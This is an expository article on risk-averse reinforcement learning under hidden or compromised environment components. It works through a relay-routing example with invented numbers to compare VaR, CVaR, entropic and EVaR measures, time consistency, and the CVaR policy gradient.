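# Risk-averse reinforcement learning when parts of the environment are unknown and possibly hostile

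## A decision-maker that relies on parts it cannot see or trust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. Most methods aim for the highest average reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives extra weight to bad outcomes and accepts a somewhat lower average in exchange for fewer or smaller disasters. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, name driving, robotics, healthcare and economics as fields where researchers have wanted such caution.

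The problem becomes harder when the agent depends on someone else's equipment. For instance, a radio transmitter may send its traffic through a relay that another company runs. The transmitter cannot see inside the relay or rule out that an intruder has taken it over. Here, a *hidden component* is a part of the environment that affects outcomes but whose inner state the agent cannot observe. A *compromised component* is a hidden component that an opponent controls.

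### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define it, an MDP consists of a set of states (the situations the agent may be in), a starting state, a set of actions, and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ once the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" signals that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each choice, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. One complete run of the task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return:

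$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the transitions involve chance, the return $G$ is random, so even if the policy stays the same, its return can vary from one run to the next. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[G]$.

Many learning algorithms work through the Q-value, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the Bellman equation for it as

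$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

In this equation, an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent does next. This lets the agent learn a long-run value one step at a time. It compares its current estimate of the Q-value with the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state, then adjusts the current estimate to narrow the gap. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these estimates. Because the Q-value is an expectation, a rare disaster affects it only in proportion to the disaster's probability.

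### The relay example

A small example with invented numbers makes this concrete. In each frame, a short slot of transmission time, a transmitter chooses between two routes. Its own link yields 6 units for certain. An outside relay yields 10 units in an ordinary frame and a loss of 40 in a frame in which an attack strikes, and attacks strike with probability 5%. The mean yield of the relay is

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-40) = 7.5$$

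That is more than 6, so an agent that maximises the average uses the relay in every frame. For a general attack probability $p$, the mean is $10 - 50p$, which falls to 6 at $p = 0.08$, so the agent always uses the relay when $p$ is below 8% and always uses its own link when $p$ is higher. The size of the worst loss affects its choice only through the mean.

Over an episode of 100 frames without discounting, the decision-maker's own link returns exactly 600. The relay returns 750 on average, but less than 600 in the about 6% of episodes with nine or more attacks. Whether an average gain of 150 units justifies that risk depends on the decision-maker's preferences. Ranking the two options by expected return favours the relay without making that preference explicit. Other summaries of the same distribution can favour the own link, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen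 share of the worst outcomes.

Real networks often have this form. In an overlay network, one operator manages a set of nodes that exchange traffic across an underlying infrastructure, the underlay. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) gives security and economics as the reasons for building networks this way, and cites caching, routing and security overlays as examples. The operator fully controls only the overlay. The underlay is a black box, and it may run old protocols that nobody on the overlay side has documented.

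Liang and Modiano (2019), in *Optimal Network Control in Partially-Controllable Networks*, construct a case in which an uncontrollable node defeats Backpressure, a well-known routing rule that favours the neighbour whose queue is short relative to the sender's own. Traffic has to get from node 1 to node 4, and node 1 can send packets to node 2 or node 5. Node 2 passes everything to node 3, so its queue is always empty, but node 3 keeps every packet it receives. Node 1 therefore sends all its traffic to node 2 and delivers nothing, although the route through node 5 works. Backpressure is proven to maximise throughput in networks whose operator controls every node. The proof fails here because node 3's queue is hidden from node 1, even without an attacker. Liang and Modiano propose algorithms that learn how the uncontrollable nodes behave.

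### Hidden states and belief

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP to cases where the agent cannot see the environment's true state. The agent instead receives an observation whose probability depends on that state. It can keep a *belief*, the probability it assigns to each possible state given its past actions and observations. After each new observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the states that made the observation likely and lowering that of the others.

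Suppose the relay in the example has a 10% chance of being compromised, a compromised relay attacks in half of its frames, and a sound relay never does harm. The chance of an attack in the first frame is then 0.1 × 0.5, the same 5% as before. After one frame without an attack, the probability that the relay is compromised falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%. An attack would prove that the relay is compromised.

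| What the agent has seen | Belief that the relay is compromised | Chance of attack in the next frame | Mean yield of the relay in the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 5% | 7.5 |
| One clean frame | 5.3% | 2.6% | 8.7 |
| Five clean frames | 0.3% | 0.2% | 9.9 |
| One attack | 100% | 50% | −15 |

An agent that tracks this belief leaves the relay for good after the first attack. If attacks were instead independent accidents with a 5% chance per frame, the first frame would look the same, but an attack would not change the chance of another, and the agent that maximises the average would be right to stay.

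*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024, hereafter *Reinforcement Learning*) notes that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the optimal policy, so once the agent has the belief, no further detail of the history would improve its decision. It also calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". Badings and colleagues state that an algorithm can find the best policy of an ordinary MDP for expected reward in polynomial time, while for POMDPs the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance. Limiting the policy to a finite memory makes the problem decidable but may miss the best policy. Working systems therefore approximate, for example with a recurrent neural network that carries a compressed record of the past.

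### Chance, ignorance and an opponent

A hidden component can hurt the agent for three different reasons, and the relay's 5% could stand for any of them.

An action's outcome may vary by chance. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates repeatedly under the same force but never reaches quite the same speed. More data will not reduce this randomness, called aleatoric uncertainty, because it remains even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. The agent can only decide how much weight to give bad outcomes and choose its actions accordingly, or find an action with less variable results.

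Ignorance of how the component works is a different matter. Badings and colleagues take a car whose mass the engineer knows only to lie between 950 and 1050 kg. The mass is a fixed fact, and weighing the car would settle it. Uncertainty of this kind, epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as data come in, so one remedy is to go and collect some. Until then the agent can guard against every model it cannot exclude. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of those models (the ambiguity set), the cautious objective is

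$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}^M_\pi[G]$$

that is, the policy whose expected return is highest under the model that suits it worst. An agent that knows only that the relay's attack probability lies between 2% and 12% faces a mean yield anywhere from 9 down to 4. By the max-min rule it stays on its own link, and it would change its mind if evidence brought the upper end below 8%.

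Researchers disagree about whether to express ignorance as a probability. The belief in the table needed a starting figure of 10%, which somebody has to supply. Badings and colleagues argue that there is no logical ground for treating the mass as random without information about how likely each possible mass is, though a Bayesian treatment is possible when that information exists. The objection is strong for a relay whose owner publishes nothing. The max-min rule avoids it, but someone must still judge which attack probabilities to include in the set. If the agent had allowed for attack probabilities only up to 7%, the same rule would have sent it to the relay.

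Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, who reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022, make a similar distinction in different terms. A *domain risk* is a bad outcome of an action that could have turned out better from the same state. An *exploration risk* is a bad outcome of an action that the agent does not yet know well enough, and sufficient knowledge can remove it. For example, falling into a hole in a perfectly predictable world is an exploration risk for a robot, because it can learn to walk around the hole. Slipping at random is a domain risk. Their definition of a risk factor covers both kinds but does not list an opponent separately.

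An opponent needs a separate model because past data predict its behavior less reliably than they predict that of a coin or a car. If someone chooses when the relay attacks, the 5% attack rate is only a record of past choices. It may reflect how little the transmitter used the relay at the time, and it may change as soon as the transmitter comes to rely on the relay. The worst the relay can do is attack in every frame, yielding −40 each time, and against that possibility the transmitter's own link is worth its full 6. A stochastic game, which is an MDP with a second player who makes some of the moves, fits this case. The max-min formula can also describe it, but the minimum then represents a deliberate choice instead of missing knowledge. An agent that only lacks knowledge can hope to learn what it needs, but an agent with an opponent has to consider how the opponent will respond to whatever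 it learns.

An agent that mistakes accidents for hostility abandons the relay and needlessly gives up 1.5 units per frame. If it mistakes hostility for accidents, it keeps returning to a relay whose controller has decided to attack.

### What an opponent may do, and what each side may know

Wu and colleagues classify attacks on learning agents by their target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy itself. For an opponent who controls a hidden component, most of these attacks amount to changing what happens or falsifying what the agent sees. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates attacks on the transition dynamics from attacks on observations. It adds that the effects of an attack compound along the trajectory in reinforcement learning, because one bad step changes the state from which the agent takes the next,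 whereas in ordinary pattern recognition a disturbance spoils only a single answer.

A relay that loses or damages traffic changes what happens. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies this kind of harm in a centrally controlled team, where some members may secretly replace the actions the controller assigns them. These failures are "Byzantine", a computing term for a part that appears to work while doing the wrong thing. Filtering out suspicious messages does not help, because the damage comes from the actions.

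Falsified observations distort the agent's belief. Every row of the table above assumes that the agent can tell a clean frame from an attacked one. If the relay confirms delivery of packets that never arrived, the agent records an attacked frame as clean, and its trust in the relay rises with each loss. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026), a paper on communication between vehicles, warns that belief updates can become overconfident or unstable when observations are sparse, noisy or under an attacker's influence. This warning is a criticism of earlier work, not a measured result, but Bayes' rule supports it, because the rule takes the observation model as given and a false model gives confident wrong answers.

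The opponent may also build up trust before it attacks. Many defences in wireless networks keep a trust score for each neighbour. The review *Malicious node aware wireless multi hop networks* (2025) describes schemes that drop a node from the routes once its score falls below a threshold. In an on-off attack, a node exploits such a score by behaving well until it is trusted and then doing harm. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) ranks this among the hardest attacks to detect. The relay example shows why. Suppose a compromised relay behaves perfectly for its first 20 frames, while the agent still assumes that a compromised relay attacks half the time. By frame 20 the agent's belief that the relay is compromised has fallen to about one in nine million. The correct figure is still 10%, because a patient opponent and a sound relay produce the same 20 clean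 frames.

An opponent that waits before attacking, however, benefits the agent in the meantime. Each honest frame earns the agent 4 units more than its own link would, and an attack leaves it 46 units worse off than that link would. An agent that leaves for good after the first attack therefore gains from having used the relay if at least twelve honest frames came before the attack, and loses otherwise. This helps to explain the design in *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), a proposal for servers that store content near its users. Its correction parameter stops a server from gaining high trust through a few good interactions, so a malicious server has to provide sustained good service first. The calculation fails if the loss from one attack has no limit, or if the opponent can return under a new identity with a clean record, which the biologically inspired trust model's paper lists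 as white-washing.

How dangerous each of these abilities is depends on what the opponent knows. In *Optimal control for networks with unobservable malicious nodes* (Liu and Modiano, 2021), the adversary plans its next move from the whole history up to the previous time slot. Sun and Wang distinguish an insider, who sees the agent's planned action before interfering, from a blind attacker, who doesn't. A fixed, predictable policy does as well as any against the insider, but choosing at random can be essential against the blind attacker. For example, if the opponent can attack one of two outside relays per frame, an insider always hits the relay in use, for −40. If the agent chooses between the relays by coin toss, a blind attacker hits the one in use only half the time, which raises the mean to −15. This is a large gain, but still doesn't justify leaving the agent's own link.

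The agent's knowledge varies as much. In the basic relay example, it knows the attack probability exactly, which is a generous assumption. Liu and Modiano's controller occasionally gets estimates, possibly wrong, of the queues at the malicious nodes, and they use "malicious" to include nodes that the controller simply cannot control. Sun and Wang's learner sees the state, its own planned action, the reward and the next state, but not which team members are compromised, what they changed, or what action the team actually carried out.

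Sun and Wang prove a limit on what the learner can achieve with so little information. They measure *security regret*, which is the gap in each episode between the best worst-case return that any policy could guarantee and the worst-case return of the policy the learner used. They construct two environments in which the same opponent behaviour is possible and produces identical records of everything the learner can observe. Any algorithm has expected security regret of at least $K/2$ after $K$ episodes in at least one of the two. This holds even if the algorithm knows which member is compromised, and even though it has lost nothing so far compared with the best guarantee.

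The same reasoning applies to relays. If two outside relays have both served faithfully but only one can do serious damage, the record looks the same whichever one it is. Any split of traffic therefore sends at least half to the dangerous relay in one of the two cases, and more frames of good service do not help. This result depends on the opponent holding back. Sun and Wang point out that if the opponent's actual behaviour is close to the worst it could do, the hidden part of the regret shrinks towards zero, and the agent can learn a secure policy from what it sees.

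## Measures of risk and what each makes of a rare attack

A risk measure turns the distribution of the return into one number, and the agent picks the policy with the highest number. The agent's own link has a certain yield, so every measure in this section gives it exactly 6. The relay has two possible outcomes with a mean of 7.5, so an agent that uses the mean picks the relay. Several other measures, applied to the same two outcomes, reverse the choice. The formulas here apply to rewards, so higher is better, whereas much of the literature measures costs.

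### Quantiles and tail averages

Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the highest amount that the return reaches or exceeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{t : P(X \ge t) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

At $\alpha = 10\%$, the VaR is the largest amount that the relay's yield reaches or exceeds in at least 90% of frames. The relay yields 10 units in 95% of frames, so its VaR is 10 and the agent uses it. The attack does not affect this VaR, which would still be 10 if the loss were 40 million. At 5% the VaR is also 10, and at any level below 5% it drops to −40. Petrik (2023) makes the same objection in the lecture slides *Safe RL*, using two profit distributions that share a VaR of −8.2 although one has a much worse tail.

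Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the tail. Its general definition is an optimisation over a threshold $z$, a form that Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, trace to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_z \Big( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-X)_+\big] \Big)$$

The term $(z-X)_+$ is the shortfall of the return below the threshold, or zero if there is none. For the relay, a threshold between −40 and 10 leaves a shortfall only in an attacked frame, and its size is $z+40$. The expression in brackets is then $z - 0.05(z+40)/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 5%, this rises with $z$ up to $z = 10$. Beyond that point clean frames fall short as well, and the expression declines. The best threshold is therefore 10, which gives

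$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{relay}] = 10 - \frac{2.5}{\alpha} \qquad (\alpha \ge 5\%)$$

At $\alpha = 10\%$ the relay is worth −15, well below the 6 of the agent's own link. A direct count gives the same value, since half of the worst tenth of frames are attacks at −40 and half are clean frames at 10. The formula equals 6 at $\alpha = 62.5\%$, so an agent that ranks by CVaR uses the relay above that level and its own link below it. For $\alpha$ of 5% or less, the relay's value stays at −40.

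Many texts describe CVaR as the mean return given that the return is no higher than the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but, Petrik warns, not for discrete ones. For example, the relay's VaR at 10% is 10 and every frame yields 10 or less, so this description gives the plain mean of 7.5. An agent built on it would always use the relay, though its programmer would believe it to be cautious.

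CVaR also ignores everything above the tail. At a level of 5% or less, the relay is worth −40 whether its clean frames yield 10 units or 10,000. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, give this as a reason for using a wider family. A spectral risk measure takes a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi[X] = \int_0^1 F_X^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

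Here $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, with the worst outcomes at small $u$, and the weights $\phi(u)$ are non-negative and integrate to 1. The mean has $\phi = 1$ everywhere. CVaR has weight $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes and zero on the rest. A mixture of the two keeps some weight on good outcomes. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at 10%, the relay's value is −3.75. The mixture ranks the relay first only when the mean has over 93% of the weight.

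### Exponential weights and a general recipe

The entropic risk measure uses no cut-off. Bad outcomes get exponentially more weight the worse they are, at a rate that the parameter $\beta > 0$ sets:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

This measure approaches the mean as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the worst possible outcome as $\beta$ grows without limit. For the relay at $\beta = 0.01$, the expectation inside the logarithm is $0.95\,e^{-0.1} + 0.05\,e^{0.4} \approx 0.934$, so the relay's value is about 6.8, which is higher than the own link's. At $\beta = 0.05$ the relay's value is about 1.1, which is lower than the own link's. The two options have equal value near $\beta = 0.019$. For small $\beta$ the measure is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance, an approximation that gives about 6.9 for the relay at $\beta = 0.01$.

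Nobody finds it easy to say what a $\beta$ of 0.019 means. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces it with a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, as in VaR and CVaR, and searches over $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{\beta>0}\Big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\alpha\Big)$$

Petrik shows that, for any return and level, VaR is at least as high as CVaR, and CVaR is at least as high as EVaR. At the 10% level, the relay's VaR is 10, its CVaR is −15 and its EVaR is about −34. EVaR is so much stricter that the agent's own link scores higher than the relay at every level below about 99%. The same $\alpha$ therefore means very different amounts of caution in different measures, and a designer who switches from CVaR to EVaR at the same level changes the agent's behaviour.

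The threshold formula for CVaR is an instance of a general recipe, the optimised certainty equivalent:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u[X] = \sup_\eta \big(\eta + \mathbb{E}[u(X-\eta)]\big)$$

The decision-maker counts on a fixed amount $\eta$ and values any surplus or shortfall against it with a concave utility function $u$, where $u(0)=0$ and the slope at 0 is 1 (or $u$ has a kink there and 1 lies between the slopes on either side). If $u$ is zero for a surplus and multiplies a shortfall by $1/\alpha$, the result is CVaR. Setting $u(t) = (1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$ gives the entropic measure. Shapiro and Li treat a still broader class, in which the risk is the best value of an ordinary expectation over some parameter. This structure helps a learning algorithm because, once the parameter is fixed, the algorithm can estimate the expectation from samples.

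### What a coherent measure guarantees

A measure is *coherent* if it has four properties. For rewards they read as follows.

- Monotonicity: a return that is at least as good in every outcome gets at least as high a value.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by a non-negative number multiplies the value by it.
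- Concavity: a mixture of two returns is worth at least the same mixture of their values, so diversifying never counts as a fault.

VaR is not concave. Suppose there are two relays like the one in the example, and attacks on them are independent. At a level of 7%, each relay alone has a VaR of 10. If a transmitter sends half its traffic through each, at least one relay is attacked in 9.75% of frames, and the VaR falls to −15. A transmitter that maximizes VaR would therefore send everything through one relay. Maximizing CVaR at the same level would lead it to split the traffic, since CVaR is about −25.7 for a single relay and −15.9 for the split.

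The entropic measure lacks positive homogeneity, so changing the units of the yields can change the agent's choice. At $\beta = 0.01$, the relay is worth 6.8 and the agent's own link 6. If an engineer records the same traffic in units one fifth the size, the yields become 50, −200 and 30. The relay is now worth about 5.6 and the own link 30, so the agent switches to its own link, although the network has not changed. To prevent the switch, the engineer would also have to divide $\beta$ by five.

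CVaR and EVaR have all four properties. Spectral measures have them if they never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. Optimised certainty equivalents have them if the utility function consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, as it does for CVaR. The last column of the table is about decisions over several frames, which come up later.

| Measure | Value of the relay in one frame | Better route | Coherent | Same verdict when applied step by step |
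|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | Relay | Yes | Yes |
| VaR at 10% | 10 | Relay | No | No |
| CVaR at 10% | −15 | Own link | Yes | No |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 10% | −3.75 | Own link | Yes | No |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 6.8 | Relay | No | Yes |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 1.1 | Own link | No | Yes |
| EVaR at 10% | −34.3 | Own link | Yes | No |
| Worst case | −40 | Own link | Yes | Yes |

Shapiro and Li prove that a large class of coherent measures, including CVaR, can change by any amount when an arbitrarily small share of the probability moves to a sufficiently extreme outcome. If one attack in five caused a loss of 4,000 units instead of 40, the relay's CVaR at 10% would fall from −15 to −411, while its VaR would remain at 10. Shapiro and Li take this as a reason to consider VaR where robustness to outliers is a concern, but they mention that others count the same sensitivity in CVaR's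 favour. The others have the better case when an agent must guard against a rare attack, because the attack is itself the outlier. The sensitivity is a weakness, however, if the extreme figure is a recording error or a forgery.

### The opponent hidden in CVaR

Every coherent measure has a second description. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, state the theorem for costs: a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions. For rewards, "worst" means lowest. In the case of CVaR, the set has a simple form, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) writes with weights $\xi$ on the outcomes:

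$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_\xi \mathbb{E}[\xi X] \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

An imaginary opponent picks the weights by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1.

To prove this, consider any allowed weights $\xi$ and any threshold $z$. Because the weights average 1, $\mathbb{E}[\xi X] = z - \mathbb{E}[\xi(z-X)]$. Because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, $\xi(z-X)$ is at most $(z-X)_+/\alpha$. The opponent therefore cannot push the mean below $z - \mathbb{E}[(z-X)_+]/\alpha$. This holds for every $z$, so the opponent cannot push the mean below CVaR. It can reach CVaR exactly by setting $z$ to the VaR, giving every outcome below $z$ the full weight $1/\alpha$ and every outcome above $z$ zero weight, and putting whatever weight is left on $z$ itself.

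At $\alpha = 10\%$ the opponent can multiply probabilities by up to ten. It raises the relay's attack probability from 5% to 50%, and the mean becomes $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-40) = -15$, as before. The choice switches at $\alpha = 0.625$ because the own link has the higher mean once the attack probability exceeds 8%, and the opponent can raise 5% to 8% when $1/\alpha$ is 1.6. Someone who suspects that attacks may be up to three times as frequent as recorded should therefore set $\alpha$ to about a third.

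EVaR gives the opponent a different set of distributions to choose from. Ni and Lai (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk*, describe this set as all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and the limit is $-\log\alpha$ in the notation used here. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the opponent can raise the attack probability to about 89%. Ni and Lai build a class of coherent measures by replacing this divergence with others.

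None of these opponents can raise an outcome's probability from zero. Ni and Lai require this of every distribution in the set, and for CVaR it follows because the opponent can only multiply a probability by up to $1/\alpha$. If the agent's model of the relay contains no attacks, the relay's CVaR is therefore 10 at every level, however small. Switching to the worst case doesn't help, because it covers only outcomes with positive probability in the model. Iancu and colleagues delete zero-probability outcomes at the start of their general framework and remark that nothing is lost. That is mathematically correct, but an engineer who deletes an attack because it has never happened may be making a serious mistake.

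Probabilities close to zero cause a milder form of the same problem. At $\alpha = 10\%$ the agent leaves the relay only if the attack probability in its model is above 0.8%. The belief calculation in the previous section gave less than 0.2% after five clean frames. At that figure the relay's CVaR is about 9.1, so an opponent that behaves well for five frames can get the cautious agent to use the relay, as well as the average-maximising one. CVaR guards against attacks that are more frequent than the model predicts, up to a known factor. It does not protect against an attack that is missing from the model. For that, the agent needs an ambiguity set that includes a model with that attack.

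### Why a cautious plan can fall apart midway

So far the agent has made one decision about one frame. Over an episode, it can apply a risk measure once to the total return, which is *static* risk, or again at each step to the return still to come. Both approaches give the same plan when the measure is the mean, but different plans with most other measures.

Iancu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an example adapted from earlier work. A coin that lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6 will be tossed twice. A contract costs 100 if the two results differ and nothing if they match. Before the first toss, the probability that the results will differ is 0.48 for either coin, so the worst expected cost is 48 and the contract looks better than a certain cost of 50. After the first toss, whatever the result, the worse coin has a 60% chance of giving a different second result. The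 worst expected cost is now 60, so the contract looks worse than the certain cost of 50. The decision-maker knew before the first toss that its preference would reverse.

CVaR causes the same problem in the relay example. Suppose a transmitter has committed the first of two frames to the relay, can choose either link for the second, and models attacks as independent accidents. The best plan for maximizing CVaR at 10% over both frames is to use its own link after a clean first frame and the relay again after an attack. Half of the worst tenth of episodes then begin with an attack and average −32.5, and the other half are clean and score 16, which gives a CVaR of −8.25. Switching to its own link after an attack would lower the CVaR to −9. An episode that begins with an attack is in the worst tenth whatever happens next, so only the average result of the second frame still matters, and that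 is higher with the relay.

If the attack happens and the agent recomputes CVaR at 10% for the remaining frame, the relay scores −15 and its own link scores 6, so the agent drops its plan. This leaves it worse off by its original objective. Dropping the plan can even remove the reason to start with the relay. At $\alpha = 62\%$ and with a free choice in both frames, the best plan starts with the relay and scores about 12.09, slightly more than the 12 from the agent's own link. If the agent abandons that plan after an attack, the score falls to about 11.97, so using its own link from the start would have been better.

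A measure is *time consistent* if its successive evaluations cannot conflict in this way. Moghimi and Ku point out that under static measures, the agent's effective caution depends on its luck. After good outcomes it becomes more careful, to protect what it has, which they admit may seem unintuitive. It also becomes less careful after bad outcomes, and so takes the relay again right after a loss. That is reasonable only if attacks are accidents and not proof that the relay is compromised, as they were in the earlier belief calculation.

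### Repairs

The most direct way to consistency is to make the step-by-step calculation the objective. Nested CVaR applies the measure at every stage to the reward plus the value of what follows:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[r_1 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[r_2 + \cdots]]\big]$$

A nested risk measure has a Bellman equation, so the agent can plan backwards from the end. Iancu and colleagues cite a theorem that every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form, and *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) builds a theory of MDPs on nested measures.

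The result can be far more pessimistic than the designer intended. For 100 independent frames on the relay, nested CVaR at 10% is $100 \times (-15) = -1500$, as if half of all frames brought an attack. The static CVaR of the same episode is about 545, which corresponds to nine attacks in a hundred frames. The own link, at 600, is better under both measures. At milder levels the two can disagree, since using the relay throughout beats the own link from about $\alpha = 24\%$ under the static measure but only above 62.5% under the nested one. The nested measure is more pessimistic because it does not account for good and bad luck largely cancelling out over a long episode.

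Nesting isn't always more cautious, however. Iancu and colleagues prove that applying a measure repeatedly need not give a higher estimate of risk than applying it once, even for CVaR. For example, suppose a transmitter sends one frame through a relay. There is a 5% chance that the relay has failed, which loses 40 for certain, and if it hasn't failed, there is a 5% chance of attack. The total chance of loss is 9.75%, and the static CVaR at 10% is −38.75. If the agent learns of a failure before it learns of an attack, the nested value is only −27.5. The distribution of the return is the same, but the nested value depends on the order in which the agent learns of these events. Petrik lists this dependence among the drawbacks of nesting, along with the difficulty of interpreting the number.

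Another repair keeps the static objective and expands the agent's state. With the threshold $z$ fixed in the CVaR formula, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below $z$. This is an ordinary average, so the agent can minimise it step by step if its state includes the reward collected so far and, if rewards are discounted, the current discount. An outer search finds the best $z$. In the two-frame example, the threshold is 16. After a clean frame the agent needs 6 more, which its own link delivers exactly. After an attack it needs 56, which it cannot reach. Minimising expected shortfall then means maximising expected reward, so the agent chooses the relay, which yields more on average. The agent has no reason to abandon this plan as long as it keeps its original threshold.

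A popular alternative is for the agent to add a changing risk level to its state instead of the accumulated reward. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for CVaR and EVaR this method can miss the best policy however finely the programmer divides the risk levels, although earlier papers had claimed otherwise. The method does work for VaR.

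Shapiro and Li start from a given policy that no other policy beats in every outcome, and construct step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time consistent. Because these measures depend on the policy, the construction can be used to justify an existing plan but not to find a new one.

The entropic measure needs no repair. If the agent first computes the entropic value of what lies ahead for each possible situation at time $t$, and then the entropic value of those numbers, the inner logarithm and the outer exponential cancel:

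$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta\big[\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X \mid \text{information at } t]\big] = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X]$$

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts the measure for this reason. According to Shapiro and Li, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures that depend on the distribution alone and break down into one-step measures of the same kind. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a proof that dropping positive homogeneity adds only the entropic family, provided the other properties and some technical conditions still hold. A designer who wants an intermediate degree of caution must therefore give up coherence, consistency or the rule that equal distributions get equal values.

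In the relay example, the entropic value of 100 independent frames is 100 times that of one frame, so the switch stays at $\beta \approx 0.019$ for an episode of any length. With discounting, the agent has to use $\beta\gamma^t$ at time $t$, as Petrik shows, and so becomes less cautious as the episode goes on. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that, without discounting, the entropic value can fall to minus infinity if $\beta$ is too large, even when every policy eventually ends the episode and the mean is finite. EVaR stays finite in the same tasks. An agent can optimise it by solving the entropic problem for a range of $\beta$ and keeping the best result. This combines a coherent objective with step-by-step planning, provided the agent does not choose a new $\beta$ partway through the episode.

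## Learning a risk-averse policy from samples when harm is rare

The calculations so far assumed that the agent knows the distribution of the return. A learning agent has only the episodes it has run. If harm is rare, few of those episodes include it, and any estimate of a cautious risk measure, along with any policy change based on that estimate, depends on those few.

### The CVaR policy gradient

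A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps in the direction that raises the objective. It learns from episodes alone, without a model of the environment. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted the method to CVaR in 2015.

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and record each return $R_i$.
2. Find the threshold $\hat q$, the highest return among the worst share $\alpha$ of the batch.
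3. Discard every episode with a return above the threshold.
4. Change the policy according to the remaining episodes, each with weight $R_i - \hat q$.

The estimated gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \hat J_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The inner sum is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. Its weight is never positive, so the step makes the actions of bad episodes less likely, especially those of the worst episodes. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

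The formula follows from the threshold definition of CVaR. At the best threshold, moving the threshold slightly leaves CVaR unchanged, so only the policy's effect on the expected shortfall matters. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability.

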